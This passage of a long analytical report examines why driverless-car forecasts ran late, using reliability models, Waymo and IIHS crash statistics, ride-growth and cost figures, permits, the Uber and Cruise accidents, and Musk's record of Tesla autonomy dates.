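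Misjudging how fast a driverless car is improving usually throws a forecast off by more than misjudging how reliable the car is now. A forecaster who thinks the car is ten times as reliable as it is will be off by the time it takes to improve tenfold. One who thinks it is improving twice as fast as it is will have to wait twice as long as expected, whatever the target. The typical wait for driverless cars was about twice what companies had forecast, or longer, so an error of this kind would be enough to explain the median delay. Other explanations are possible, since some companies missed their dates for lack of money.

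Karpathy explains the long wait as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90 per cent of the time has the first nine, and the next nines are 99 per cent, 99.9 per cent and so on. Karpathy told Patel that "every single nine is the same amount of work". Each improvement looks smaller to an outside observer but takes as long as the one before. Karpathy thought Tesla had got through two or three nines in five years, or one every 1.7 to 2.5 years. At that pace, the car in the example would need between four and a half and nearly seven years.

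This is Karpathy's recollection, and he was unsure of the count. Human drivers also supervised Tesla's cars throughout. Still, the pace he estimated after five years as an engineer inside Tesla would have made most of the forecasts for 2018 to 2021 look doubtful when companies issued them.

It is also fairly optimistic to assume that each nine takes equal work. In *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2024), Perrone, who founded a robotics company, uses a standard model from reliability engineering in which the failure rate falls as a power of the miles tested. He suggests an exponent of 0.3 to 0.5. At 0.5, each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes 100 times as many miles as the fleet has already driven, and at 0.3, about 2,000 times as many. A company could keep adding nines at a steady pace only if its fleet, or its simulated driving,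 grew enormously fast.

The model shows how much depends on the exponent, but its illustrative numbers greatly overstate the risk. Even with the higher exponent, they imply that a fleet would still cause more than one death per million miles after driving 270 million miles. Waymo has now driven about that far, and its rate of crashes with a death or serious injury is roughly a hundredth of that rate.

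Patel raised an objection with Karpathy that bears on any forecast made today. Developers spent much of the decade teaching cars to see reliably and to respond sensibly to situations outside their training, such as a person waving traffic down a different road. Newer general-purpose models may already have some of that ability, so the next nines of reliability could take less work. Karpathy agreed that such models generalise more widely but doubted how much came "for free", since they still made many mistakes.

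### A first step or steady progress

Mitchell, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, opens her paper with forecasts that driverless cars would arrive by 2020. She traces overconfidence about AI to four fallacies, of which the most relevant to demonstrations is the "first-step fallacy". People see a machine do something impressive and assume it is on a continuous path to the final goal, so that any improvement counts as progress. To illustrate the fallacy, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus cited his brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

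The table above assumes that a car can keep making tenfold gains with the same methods. If those methods stop improving reliability at one failure in 50,000 miles, the forecast date is worthless, because further gains will require a new method.

People find a demonstration so persuasive because they judge how hard a task is by how hard it feels, which is another of Mitchell's fallacies. Much of what people do without effort, such as walking down a crowded pavement, is very difficult for machines. An experienced driver hardly notices working out that a man at the kerb is about to cross. A passenger in a driverless car can easily miss how much of driving depends on such judgements, and how few of them a short trip tests.

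But Mitchell was writing mainly about the path from narrow AI to human-level intelligence, where nobody knows whether the steps connect. They did connect for driving on the streets of a few cities. Google's project went from Karpathy's perfect ride to a driverless service by improving at the same task, though with much better neural networks than it had in 2014. People who forecast a launch from such rides were right that it would come but underestimated how long it would take. Mitchell's argument gives no way to tell in advance whether early progress will lead to the goal, and it can also lead people to expect too little. She listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest things for machines, and within two years chatbots were doing it well.

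### The crash record in 2026

Waymo's cars have now driven far enough to show how reliable they are, at least at avoiding injuries. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta areas. It compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same places, using methods described in its peer-reviewed papers, the latest of which covered 56.7 million miles.

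| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer | 85–99% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer | 79–85% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer | 77–85% fewer |

The intervals in the table are based on Waymo's crash counts (about 3, 183 and 80) and reflect only random variation in them. The counts include crashes that other drivers caused.

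Waymo's 271 million miles is almost exactly the minimum distance RAND gave for assessing deaths. At the national rate in the RAND report, about three people would die over that distance, which is too few to support a firm conclusion about a car that is only somewhat safer. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it publishes no separate comparison for them.

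The human figures are averages that include drunk and exhausted drivers, so they don't show how Waymo compares with sober, attentive drivers. They also exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven much less, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say Waymo's cars keep to city roads that the company has mapped in advance. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, its cars would still have about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

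The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Companies have had to report almost any contact to the federal government, while people report only the more serious crashes. To make the two comparable, Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS read the description of every incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22 per cent of the 736 crashes involving Level 4 cars between July 2021 and the end of 2024.

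That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes that injured someone, the ratio is 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32), close to Waymo's own result. The records don't show whether anybody was hurt in seven more Waymo crashes. If all seven caused injuries, the injury ratio would be nearer 0.3, still a large improvement over human drivers.

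The results varied by city and type of crash. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, though Waymo had driven very few miles there. Waymo's cars hardly ever ran into the vehicle in front, but the evidence that other drivers hit them from behind less often is weaker. Nearly half of the cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. That can't explain the whole difference, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

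In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The result also can't be extended to other companies, because Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo. The others publish little or nothing about how far their cars drive.

### Disengagements and remote assistance

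Before there were enough driverless miles to compare crashes, journalists and investors often ranked companies by disengagements, which occur when a test car's automation switches off or its safety driver takes over. California required companies to report them each year. The number of miles per disengagement can be mistaken for a measure of reliability and used in the formula for tenfold gains.

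Most disengagements would not have led to a crash. Google reported 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles up to November 2015, or one every 1,200 miles. When its engineers replayed the drivers' takeovers in a simulator, they found 13 in which the car would otherwise have hit something, or one every 33,000 miles. The two rates differ by a factor of about 26, or 1.4 tenfold gains. At two years per tenfold gain, choosing one rate over the other would have moved a forecaster's launch date by nearly three years.

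Companies can also reduce disengagements without improving the car. They can test on empty suburban roads or tell safety drivers to wait longer before stepping in, though waiting makes the tests more dangerous. A company that tests on the hardest streets will look worse than one that avoids them, even though it is probably learning more. Once cars run without a safety driver, nobody on board can disengage the system.

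For driverless cars, the closest equivalent is remote assistance. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California and stopped for remote help 161,824 times, or once every 206 miles, according to figures published by the state's transport regulator and reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Karpathy had suspected that people were more involved in Waymo's driving than passengers realised, though he said he knew nothing about the specifics.

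Across all its cities, Waymo's cars are in an injury crash about once every 1.5 million miles, so they stop for help about 7,000 times as often as they are in such a crash. Measured by how often it needs help, the car is less reliable than the example car that was more than five years from launch. It can still carry passengers because it usually detects its own uncertainty and stops, which is usually safe on a city street. Waymo's engineers therefore didn't have to teach the car to handle every rare situation. In many of them, it only has to detect that something is odd and wait for advice. That is much easier to achieve, but less useful for a truck on a motorway.

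The same figures show why one number can't measure reliability. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California that quarter, down from 291 in the previous quarter, although its cars drove 18 per cent further. The collision rate fell from about 10.3 per million miles to 6.0, the lowest in the seven quarters for which the regulator has published comparable data. The count includes any contact, however slight, so most of the collisions were not crashes in the ordinary sense. But the rate of remote assistance stayed at 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles. If that rate doesn't fall, a fleet that drives ten times as far will need help ten times as often.

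## From one working city to many

Waymo opened its driverless service in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020, and more than two years later it was still giving only about 10,000 rides a week. Most forecasts allowed little time for expansion after a first launch. A taxi service needs cars, places to charge and clean them, permits, and a public that will tolerate occasional accidents. These needs were easy to overlook because software costs almost nothing to copy, so a car that could drive itself in one city seemed likely to do so soon in many others.

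### Waymo's growth since 2020

Waymo usually announces its weekly ride count when it passes a round number. If rides grow from *a* to *b* in *t* months, they double every *t* × ln 2 / ln(*b*/*a*) months.

| When | Rides a week | Urban areas | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 10,000 | 2 | – |
| May 2024 | 50,000 | 3 | 6.5 months |
| Aug 2024 | 100,000 | 3 | 3 months |
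| Feb 2025 | 200,000 | 3 | 6 months |
| Apr 2025 | 250,000 | 4 | 6 months |
| Mar 2026 | 500,000 | 10 | 11 months |
| Nov 2026 | Over 500,000 | 15 | Not known |

The figures for early 2023 and February 2025 come from TechCrunch. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Reaches 50,000 Paid Customer Trips A Week* (2024) and Fortune (2024) reported the two figures for 2024, and InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reported the next two. In November 2026 Waymo was still saying only "more than half a million", according to Nusca's *What California regulators want from Waymo* (2026).

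California's regulator publishes exact counts, which show the slowdown more clearly. *Visualizing Waymo’s Rise In Ridership* gives the monthly figures up to March 2025, and those for September 2025 and 2026 are derived from Hubbard.

| Period | Monthly rides at the start | Monthly rides at the end | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2023 – Apr 2024 | 38,473 | 92,002 | 5.6 months |
| Apr – Aug 2024 | 92,002 | 312,245 | 2.3 months |
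| Aug 2024 – Mar 2025 | 312,245 | 708,180 | 5.9 months |
| Mar – Sept 2025 | 708,180 | About 1,020,000 | 11.4 months |
| Sept 2025 – Sept 2026 | About 1,020,000 | 1,528,823 | 20.5 months |

Growth was fastest in the summer of 2024, when Waymo dropped its waiting list in San Francisco and had just begun charging for rides in Los Angeles. At that pace, Waymo would now be giving about 16 rides a month for every person in California. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, Abdelhalim's study of California's robotaxis, found average growth of 15 per cent a month since August 2023, as Streetsblog (2026) reported. That average hides a slowdown, since growth over the latest year was 50 per cent, or about 3.4 per cent a month.

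Two interruptions contributed to the slowdown. Waymo was giving 876,000 rides a month in California by May 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo at Nearly 1 Million Paid Trips a Month in California* (2025). Protests in Los Angeles then held ridership down until September. In May 2026 the company stopped using freeways nationwide after its cars drove into construction zones, and it gradually resumed freeway trips from late July. Weekly rides in California fell from a peak of about 330,000 in April to 315,000 in June and 288,000 in July and August. In September they reached a record 357,000, but this was only 8 per cent above April.

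The number of cars seems to matter more than either interruption. In May 2025 Waymo had about 1,500 cars and was giving some 250,000 rides a week, or 24 a day per car. By September 2026 it had at least 3,800 cars, according to Bloomberg figures cited in Herger (2026), *4 Million Trips Per Month?*. The roughly 2,150 cars in California were still giving about 24 rides a day each. The 2018 order for Jaguars was based on 50. Unless each car gives more rides, Waymo has to double its fleet to double its rides.

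These figures can also be used to estimate the missing national count. California had about 57 per cent of Waymo's cars, so if cars elsewhere were just as busy, Waymo was giving about 630,000 rides a week in September. They were probably less busy, because the service had had little time to attract customers in most of the newer cities, so the true figure is likely between 500,000 and 630,000.

Some of Waymo's own forecasts fall due at the end of 2026. In October 2025 its co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said it would offer a million rides a week by then, which now looks out of reach. In February 2026, when it served six metropolitan areas, Waymo said new investment would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities during the year (Hong 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). By the end of October it had opened in nine, though "expand into" could also cover cities where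 it is only testing. Waymo did better with its May 2025 plan to add 2,000 Jaguars by the end of 2026, which it seems to have done by September.

### Baidu and its Chinese rivals

Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, is the largest in China. It reported a peak of 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, six months after Waymo reached that number.

*百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports from Baidu's quarterly results that Apollo Go's "footprint" covered 30 cities by October 2026, twice as many as Waymo's. But the 30 seem to include places such as London and Hong Kong, where Baidu is still testing, so distance is a better comparison. Apollo Go's cars drove about 34 million kilometres (21 million miles) in the third quarter of 2026, while Waymo's drove 33.3 million miles in California alone.

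Apollo Go also appears to have stopped accelerating. Its total distance passed 390 million kilometres at the end of October 2026, up from about 240 million a year earlier, so it added roughly 37 million in an average quarter. The latest quarter was slightly below that average. Baidu did report that driverless orders in Shenzhen had risen by about 170 per cent in three months and that its fleet in Dubai had doubled, though both may have started from a small base.

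Baidu's total of 390 million kilometres is about 242 million miles, some of them with safety drivers on board. Waymo has passed 300 million miles without safety drivers, according to *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026). The two leading companies are broadly similar in size and work under very different governments, yet both have slowed down, so American regulation is unlikely to be the only obstacle.

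### The price of a car

Waymo doesn't publish what its cars cost. In January 2021 John Krafcik, then its chief executive, said that a fully equipped Waymo car cost no more than a moderately equipped Mercedes S-Class, which sold for over $100,000. If a car costs $150,000 and lasts five years at 24 rides a day, it gives about 43,800 rides, so the car itself costs about $3.40 a ride. A human driver who earns $20 an hour and completes two rides an hour costs $10 a ride.

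On these assumptions, an expensive car is affordable if it stays busy, but a cheaper one would still help. Baidu said in 2024 that its latest model cost under $30,000, which would lower the cost to about 70 cents a ride. Waymo is adding the Ojai, a cheaper vehicle built by the Chinese carmaker Zeekr, but had only about 300 in service in August 2026, according to ChinaTechNews's *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026).

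The rest of the business costs far more than the cars. Waymo's parent, Alphabet, reports Waymo's results together with those of several smaller ventures, and Hong gives the group's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 as $2.05 billion. Waymo gave about seven million rides that quarter, so the loss was nearly $300 a ride. This overstates the loss on each ride because it includes the other ventures' losses and Waymo's heavy spending on software and new cities, which would be lower per ride if Waymo gave more rides. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October. Together these would cover the group's losses at the third-quarter rate for about two and a half years.

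### Depots, staff and empty miles

Uber's drivers bring their own cars and clean, charge and park them at their own expense. A robotaxi company has to do all of this itself or pay someone else to. It needs land near its customers, a large electricity supply and people on site day and night. Neighbours may object, as they did in Santa Monica, California, where the city ordered Waymo in 2025 to stop charging cars overnight at two depots because of noise and lights.

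One way round this is to let a partner run the fleet. In Austin and Atlanta, customers book Waymo's cars through Uber, which also looks after the vehicles. Chinese companies have gone further abroad, where they mostly supply the technology while carmakers, ride-hailing platforms and local fleet operators bear much of the cost of the cars (ChinaTechNews, *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*, 2026).

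A company that owns its fleet must also decide how many cars to buy. If it buys enough for Friday night, many will sit idle on Tuesday morning, whereas human drivers go home when demand falls. Waymo's cars drive many miles empty, both to reach customers and while waiting for the next booking. The Driverless Digest's *What CPUC Data Reveals About Waymo’s Deadheading and Utilization* reports that the empty share of their miles in California fell from 51.5 per cent in January 2024 to 44.3 per cent in September 2025. The share fell to 41.1 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, then rose to 47.9 per cent in the third.

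If every mile costs the same to drive, the cost of a mile with a passenger is proportional to 1/(1 − *e*), where *e* is the share of miles driven empty. The rise in that share from 41.1 to 47.9 per cent made a mile with a passenger about 13 per cent more expensive. Hubbard suggests three possible causes: the fleet outgrew demand over the summer, Waymo was using cars to prepare for new areas, or it distributed cars less efficiently while freeways were only partly open. The first two would be temporary costs of expansion.

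Abdelhalim's study covers a longer record and gives less reason for optimism. Over about 14 million trips and 86 million miles, vehicles drove roughly 45 per cent of the distance empty, close to the figure for ordinary taxis. Forecasts of very cheap rides depend on little empty driving, and David Zipper, a transport writer, told Streetsblog that industry insiders had promised "very low levels" of it.

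### Mapping and testing

To open in a city, Waymo first maps the streets and sends out cars with specialist drivers at the wheel. It then removes the drivers, admits selected customers and finally opens the service to everyone. In August 2026 it was about to begin mapping and driving with specialists in Germany, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

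Opening a driverless service in a new city now takes much less time than it did. Waymo started testing in the Phoenix suburbs in the spring of 2016 and took four and a half years to open a driverless service to the public. It announced its plans for Tampa, Florida, in November 2025, took its first customers there at the start of September 2026, and opened to everyone on 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), less than eleven months after the announcement. Waymo was also still developing its driving software in Phoenix, so the comparison overstates how much easier mapping has become, but it does show that a system that already works in several cities needs far less preparation for the next.

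Some cities will take longer. Waymo announced New Orleans and Minneapolis at the same time as Tampa, and neither was open in September. Waymo has little experience carrying passengers in long, snowy winters like those in Minneapolis. Denver is the only city already open that regularly gets heavy snow.

Simulation may reduce the testing further. In November 2026 Baidu launched a system that it says can generate up to 100,000 kilometres of simulated driving a day, as much as a test car with a safety driver covers in three years. But Apollo Go's real cars already drive about 370,000 kilometres a day, so the simulator will be useful mainly for situations they rarely meet.

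Cities also differ in size, and a service can open in a small part of one. Phoenix and San Francisco make up more than 40 per cent of the roughly 1,600 square miles covered in Herger's list, while many of the newer services cover only 50 or 60 square miles. In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five urban areas within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

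### Permits

California requires two approvals. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where a car may drive without a driver, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. The CPUC's approval can come quickly. It approved Waymo's extension towards San José on 19 May 2025, less than eight weeks after Waymo applied (CPUC, 2025).

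The next extension took much longer. The DMV approved a far larger area, including San Diego and Sacramento, in November 2025, but the CPUC did not approve it until 14 August 2026 (CPUC, 2026). Until then, Waymo couldn't expand into parts of the state or charge Californians for rides in the Ojai (Ars Technica, *Free Waymo rides in California?*, 2026). San Diego opened less than three weeks after the CPUC's approval (Sinkewicz, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*, 2026), so Waymo was evidently ready to start there and waiting for the permit. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities once San Diego, Denver and Tampa had opened.

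Permit rules can also hold back competitors. In California in the summer of 2026, Amazon's Zoox and several other companies had only pilot permits, which don't allow them to charge fares. According to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*, Waymo therefore had the whole paid market.

Texas and Florida are easier places to start, because their state laws stop cities from making their own rules for driverless cars. In September, half of Waymo's 14 cities were in those two states. None of the 14 was in the north-east, where several of the country's biggest taxi markets are.

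### Accidents that stopped whole programmes

A company can spend years obtaining permission to operate and lose it in a day. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars, a Volvo, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other object, and each time it lost track of where she was heading. Uber's engineers had not designed it to allow for people crossing the road outside marked crossings. They had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving, and the safety driver had been streaming a television programme on a phone.

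Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days later. The company stopped all testing on public roads for nine months, closed its Arizona operation and restarted on a much smaller scale in Pittsburgh. Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora in 2020, but not solely because of the crash, since the pandemic had given the company another reason to save money. Waymo continued testing in the suburbs next to Tempe and began selling rides there later in 2018.

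In August 2023 California allowed Waymo and GM's robotaxi company, Cruise, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October another vehicle threw a pedestrian there into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car's software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

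The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. It said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented what happened by not disclosing the dragging at first. Cruise said it had shown officials the full video. The company halted its driverless cars in every city, recalled all 950 of its vehicles and dismissed about a quarter of its staff, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. In 2024 Cruise resumed testing with safety drivers. That December GM stopped funding robotaxis, after spending more than $10 billion, and moved Cruise's engineers to its work on driver assistance.

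GM said its reasons were the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. The crash had made both problems worse, because Cruise lost more than a year while Waymo grew from about 10,000 rides a week to well over 100,000. In 2021 GM had told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by the end of the decade. A forecast like that needs to allow for the chance that one serious, badly handled accident will close the business.

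Regulators have treated Waymo less harshly. In the autumn of 2026, three of its cars entered a closed construction area on Highway 101, south of San Francisco, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The DMV nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, because earlier corrections had not solved the problem. The order applied only to California, but Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

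California narrowed Waymo's operating limits and let it keep driving on the streets, which hurt it much less than the suspension had hurt Cruise. But the ban came despite Waymo's low crash rate. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Nusca that people expect robots to drive better than humans and that the difference has "gotta be magnitudes". If he is right, growth creates a problem, because a larger fleet has more embarrassing incidents unless each car also improves, and the public notices the number of incidents more than the rate.

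### The share of American travel

No official count of American ride-hailing trips exists, but company figures allow an estimate. Lyft gave 828 million rides in 2024, nearly all of them in the United States, and had roughly a quarter of the market. That implies about 3.3 billion rides a year in total, or 64 million a week. Waymo's 500,000 to 630,000 weekly rides are between 0.8 and 1 per cent of that. The market has grown since 2024, so the share may be slightly lower. Tesla's and Zoox's services are too small to change that share much.

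Waymo's share of all car travel is far smaller. At the pace of the third quarter of 2026, its cars drive 133 million miles a year in California. If each of its cars elsewhere drives as far, the national figure is about 235 million. Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year in cars and light trucks, so Waymo accounts for about 0.008 per cent, or one mile in 13,000. Counting only the miles with a passenger on board roughly halves the share.

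Waymo has therefore reached the milestone of an unsupervised public service, in 15 American cities, but is still far from wide use. It would need to provide 10 to 13 times as many rides to account for a tenth of American ride-hailing, and drive nearly 1,300 times as many miles to account for a tenth of the country's driving. San Francisco could easily give visitors the impression that robotaxis are widely used across America, because Waymo's share is much larger there. The research firm YipitData estimated in 2025 that Waymo had overtaken Lyft in the city, with about a quarter of ride-hailing trips within Waymo's service area.

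Reaching a tenth of ride-hailing would take 12-fold growth, or about 3.6 doublings, and reaching a tenth of all driving would take 1,300-fold growth, or 10.3 doublings. If rides and miles doubled every 11 months, as Waymo's rides did up to March 2026, the first would take a little over three years and the second nine and a half. At California's latest pace, a doubling every 20.5 months, they would take about six years and nearly eighteen years.

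## Tesla's yearly forecasts and the pressures that make public dates early

Waymo buys and equips its own cars and opens one area at a time, so it can grow only as fast as its fleet. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, expected Tesla to expand much faster. The company was already selling cars to the public in large numbers, and Musk believed cameras and better software would be enough to make them drive themselves. A software update could then turn most Teslas on the road into robotaxis almost at once. On that basis, he forecast a million robotaxis for 2020, when Waymo's two big orders totaled at most 82,000 cars.

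Musk has forecast driverless Teslas nearly every year since 2013, the longest public series by one forecaster. Most of the other people in this history gave only a date or two, but Musk kept giving new dates after the old ones had passed. His forecasts are therefore useful for studying why public dates stay early.

### Thirty-seven dates

Between September 2013 and January 2026, Musk made at least 37 dated forecasts about automated driving at Tesla. The count below uses the same deadline rules as before, and a forecast that came true only with a human supervising counts as partly met.

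| Made in | Forecasts | Median horizon | Met | Partly met | Missed | Not yet due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | 9 | 24 months | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 2017–2019 | 7 | 13 months | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 2020–2024 | 11 | 8 months | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2025–Jan 2026 | 10 | 5 months | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| All | 37 | 11 months | 3 | 3 | 28 | 3 |

Three of the 34 forecasts whose outcome is known came true (9 per cent). Two were about production of the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, and the third was that a single car would drive itself from the factory to its buyer's home. Another three were partly met, which brings the share to 18 per cent. None of the six meant that customers got a car they could leave to drive unsupervised.

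Musk called himself "confident" or "certain" in six of the 34 forecasts, and missed all six. He was more modest about the Cybercab in October 2024, admitting to being "a little optimistic with time frames", and it went into production in 2026 as he had forecast. If he had given every forecast a 90 per cent chance, his average Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.67, even counting the partly met ones as successes. Giving each a 50 per cent chance would have scored 0.25, and 10 per cent would have scored 0.15.

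The list probably leaves out some routine forecasts that came true. In April 2026 Musk said that version 15 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance software, would arrive "hopefully by the end of this year". Tesla began releasing it on 21 November, according to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). The list also leaves out misses. *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026) reports that in January Musk expected Europe and China to approve the supervised software in February. In December he was still waiting for approval in China and across the European Union.

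### From a sleeping passenger to a service area

Musk's promises changed along with his dates. In 2013 he expected cars to drive 90 per cent of their miles themselves within three years. In 2014 he said that by 2023 a passenger would be able to fall asleep and wake up at the destination. In October 2016 he set the goal of a demonstration drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, without anyone touching the controls. He repeated that date in April 2017, and in February 2018 said the drive could be three months away, or "six months at the outside". Tesla missed all of these dates.

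In July 2025 Musk said that robotaxis would reach "probably half the population" of the United States by the end of the year, then called this "at least our goal", subject to approval by regulators. By October the target for the end of the year was 8 to 10 metropolitan areas, according to TeslaMagz's *Tesla Q3, 2025 earnings call*. Tesla reached eight in early November 2026, ten months late. That delay was short compared with the others, but the forecast had allowed only ten weeks, so the wait was more than five times as long as Musk had said.

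| When | What Musk forecast | Due | What existed then | Slip so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2013 | Cars drive 90% of miles | Sept 2016 | Supervised motorway driving | At least 10 years |
| Oct 2014 | Passengers can sleep | 2023 | Level 2 software | At least 3 years |
| Oct 2015 | Full autonomy | Oct 2018 | Level 2 software | At least 8 years |
| Oct 2016 | Coast-to-coast demonstration | 2017 | No such drive | At least 8 years |
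| Apr 2019 | Over a million robotaxis | 2020 | None | At least 6 years |
| Jan 2025 | Unsupervised service in Austin | June 2025 | Service with staff on board | 7 months |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis for half of Americans | 2025 | Two areas, with staff on board | At least 1 year |
| Sept 2025 | No safety drivers | 2025 | Staff on board | About 8 months in Austin |
| Jan 2026 | A quarter to half of the US | 2026 | Eight areas in two states | Due this month |

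### How fast the date moved

In October 2015 Musk thought Tesla would have a fully autonomous car in "about three years", or around October 2018. In October 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, told investors that customers' cars would drive unsupervised "somewhere around Q2 next year", as Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*. Over those 11 years the target slipped by 8.7 years, to the end of June 2027, a delay of roughly 0.8 years for every year that passed.

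If a forecast date is *w* years away and moves *r* years later each year, the wait shrinks by 1 − *r* years annually, and the event arrives after *w*/(1 − *r*) years. If *w* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.79, customers would get unsupervised cars in early 2030.

This estimate is fragile because nearly all of the progress came before 2019. In February 2019, Musk was certain that by December a Tesla would be able to take its owner from a car park to any destination without help. Since then the target has moved back 7.5 years in 7.7 years, a rate (*r*) of 0.98, which would put the arrival about three decades off. The formula can't produce a useful date when *r* is so close to 1, but the rate shows that Musk's stated wait has been about a year or less for most of the past eight years.

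The promise for 2027 is also much narrower than the one from 2015. Lambert's *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (2026) reports that owners would add their cars to a fleet that Tesla manages, and that the cars would drive unsupervised only where its robotaxis already run. Mehrotra's *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet* (2026) reports that Tesla means to start with customers' Model Ys and has not said what owners would earn or who would insure the cars. Elluswamy gave no date for a car that takes a sleeping owner anywhere.

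About four million older Teslas will need new equipment to drive unsupervised. Musk said in 2016 that all new Teslas already had the hardware they would need, but in April 2026 he said that cars with Hardware 3, the computer Tesla fitted from about 2019 to 2023, "simply do not have the capability" to drive unsupervised. Electrek's *Elon Musk pushes unsupervised FSD for consumer Teslas* (2026) reported that upgrading one would mean replacing the computer and every camera.

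### Tesla's robotaxis in December 2026

Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin on 22 June 2025. Musk had announced an unsupervised launch for that month (Fortune, 2025), but an employee sat in the front passenger seat with a button to stop the car. The first rides without an employee came in January 2026. Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that by August the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without employees in the cars.

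The service has since spread to Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, San Antonio, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. In the San Francisco Bay Area, every car still has a safety driver. Lambert says this is because Tesla doesn't want to give California the data that the state requires from any system above Level 2.

By 4 December Tesla had registered 1,958 cars for driverless use in Texas, including 1,224 Cybercabs, and it had passed Waymo's count there in November. Registration permits a car to carry passengers, but a registered car may not be in service. Lambert (2026) found in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* that Tesla had 34 cars in service in Houston in late October. The service area there is about 250 square miles, or more than seven square miles per car. Tesla's eight service areas together are nearly as large as Waymo's fifteen, but area is a poor measure of how much service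 people get.

Distance is a better measure. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”* (苏, 2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxis had driven almost 2 million miles unsupervised by the end of September. Waymo's cars drive more than that in California in a week. But Tesla's total was growing by at least 10 per cent a week, and on 2 December the company announced 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this figure may include supervised driving. If it doesn't, the total grew by nearly 20 per cent a week for nine weeks, which is fast but possible.

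Tesla has an advantage in supply. 苏 puts the Texas factory's capacity at more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, many times the size of Waymo's fleet. At that rate, Tesla would need up to eight years to build the million robotaxis that Musk forecast for 2020, unless customers' cars also joined the fleet.

### Forecasts due this month

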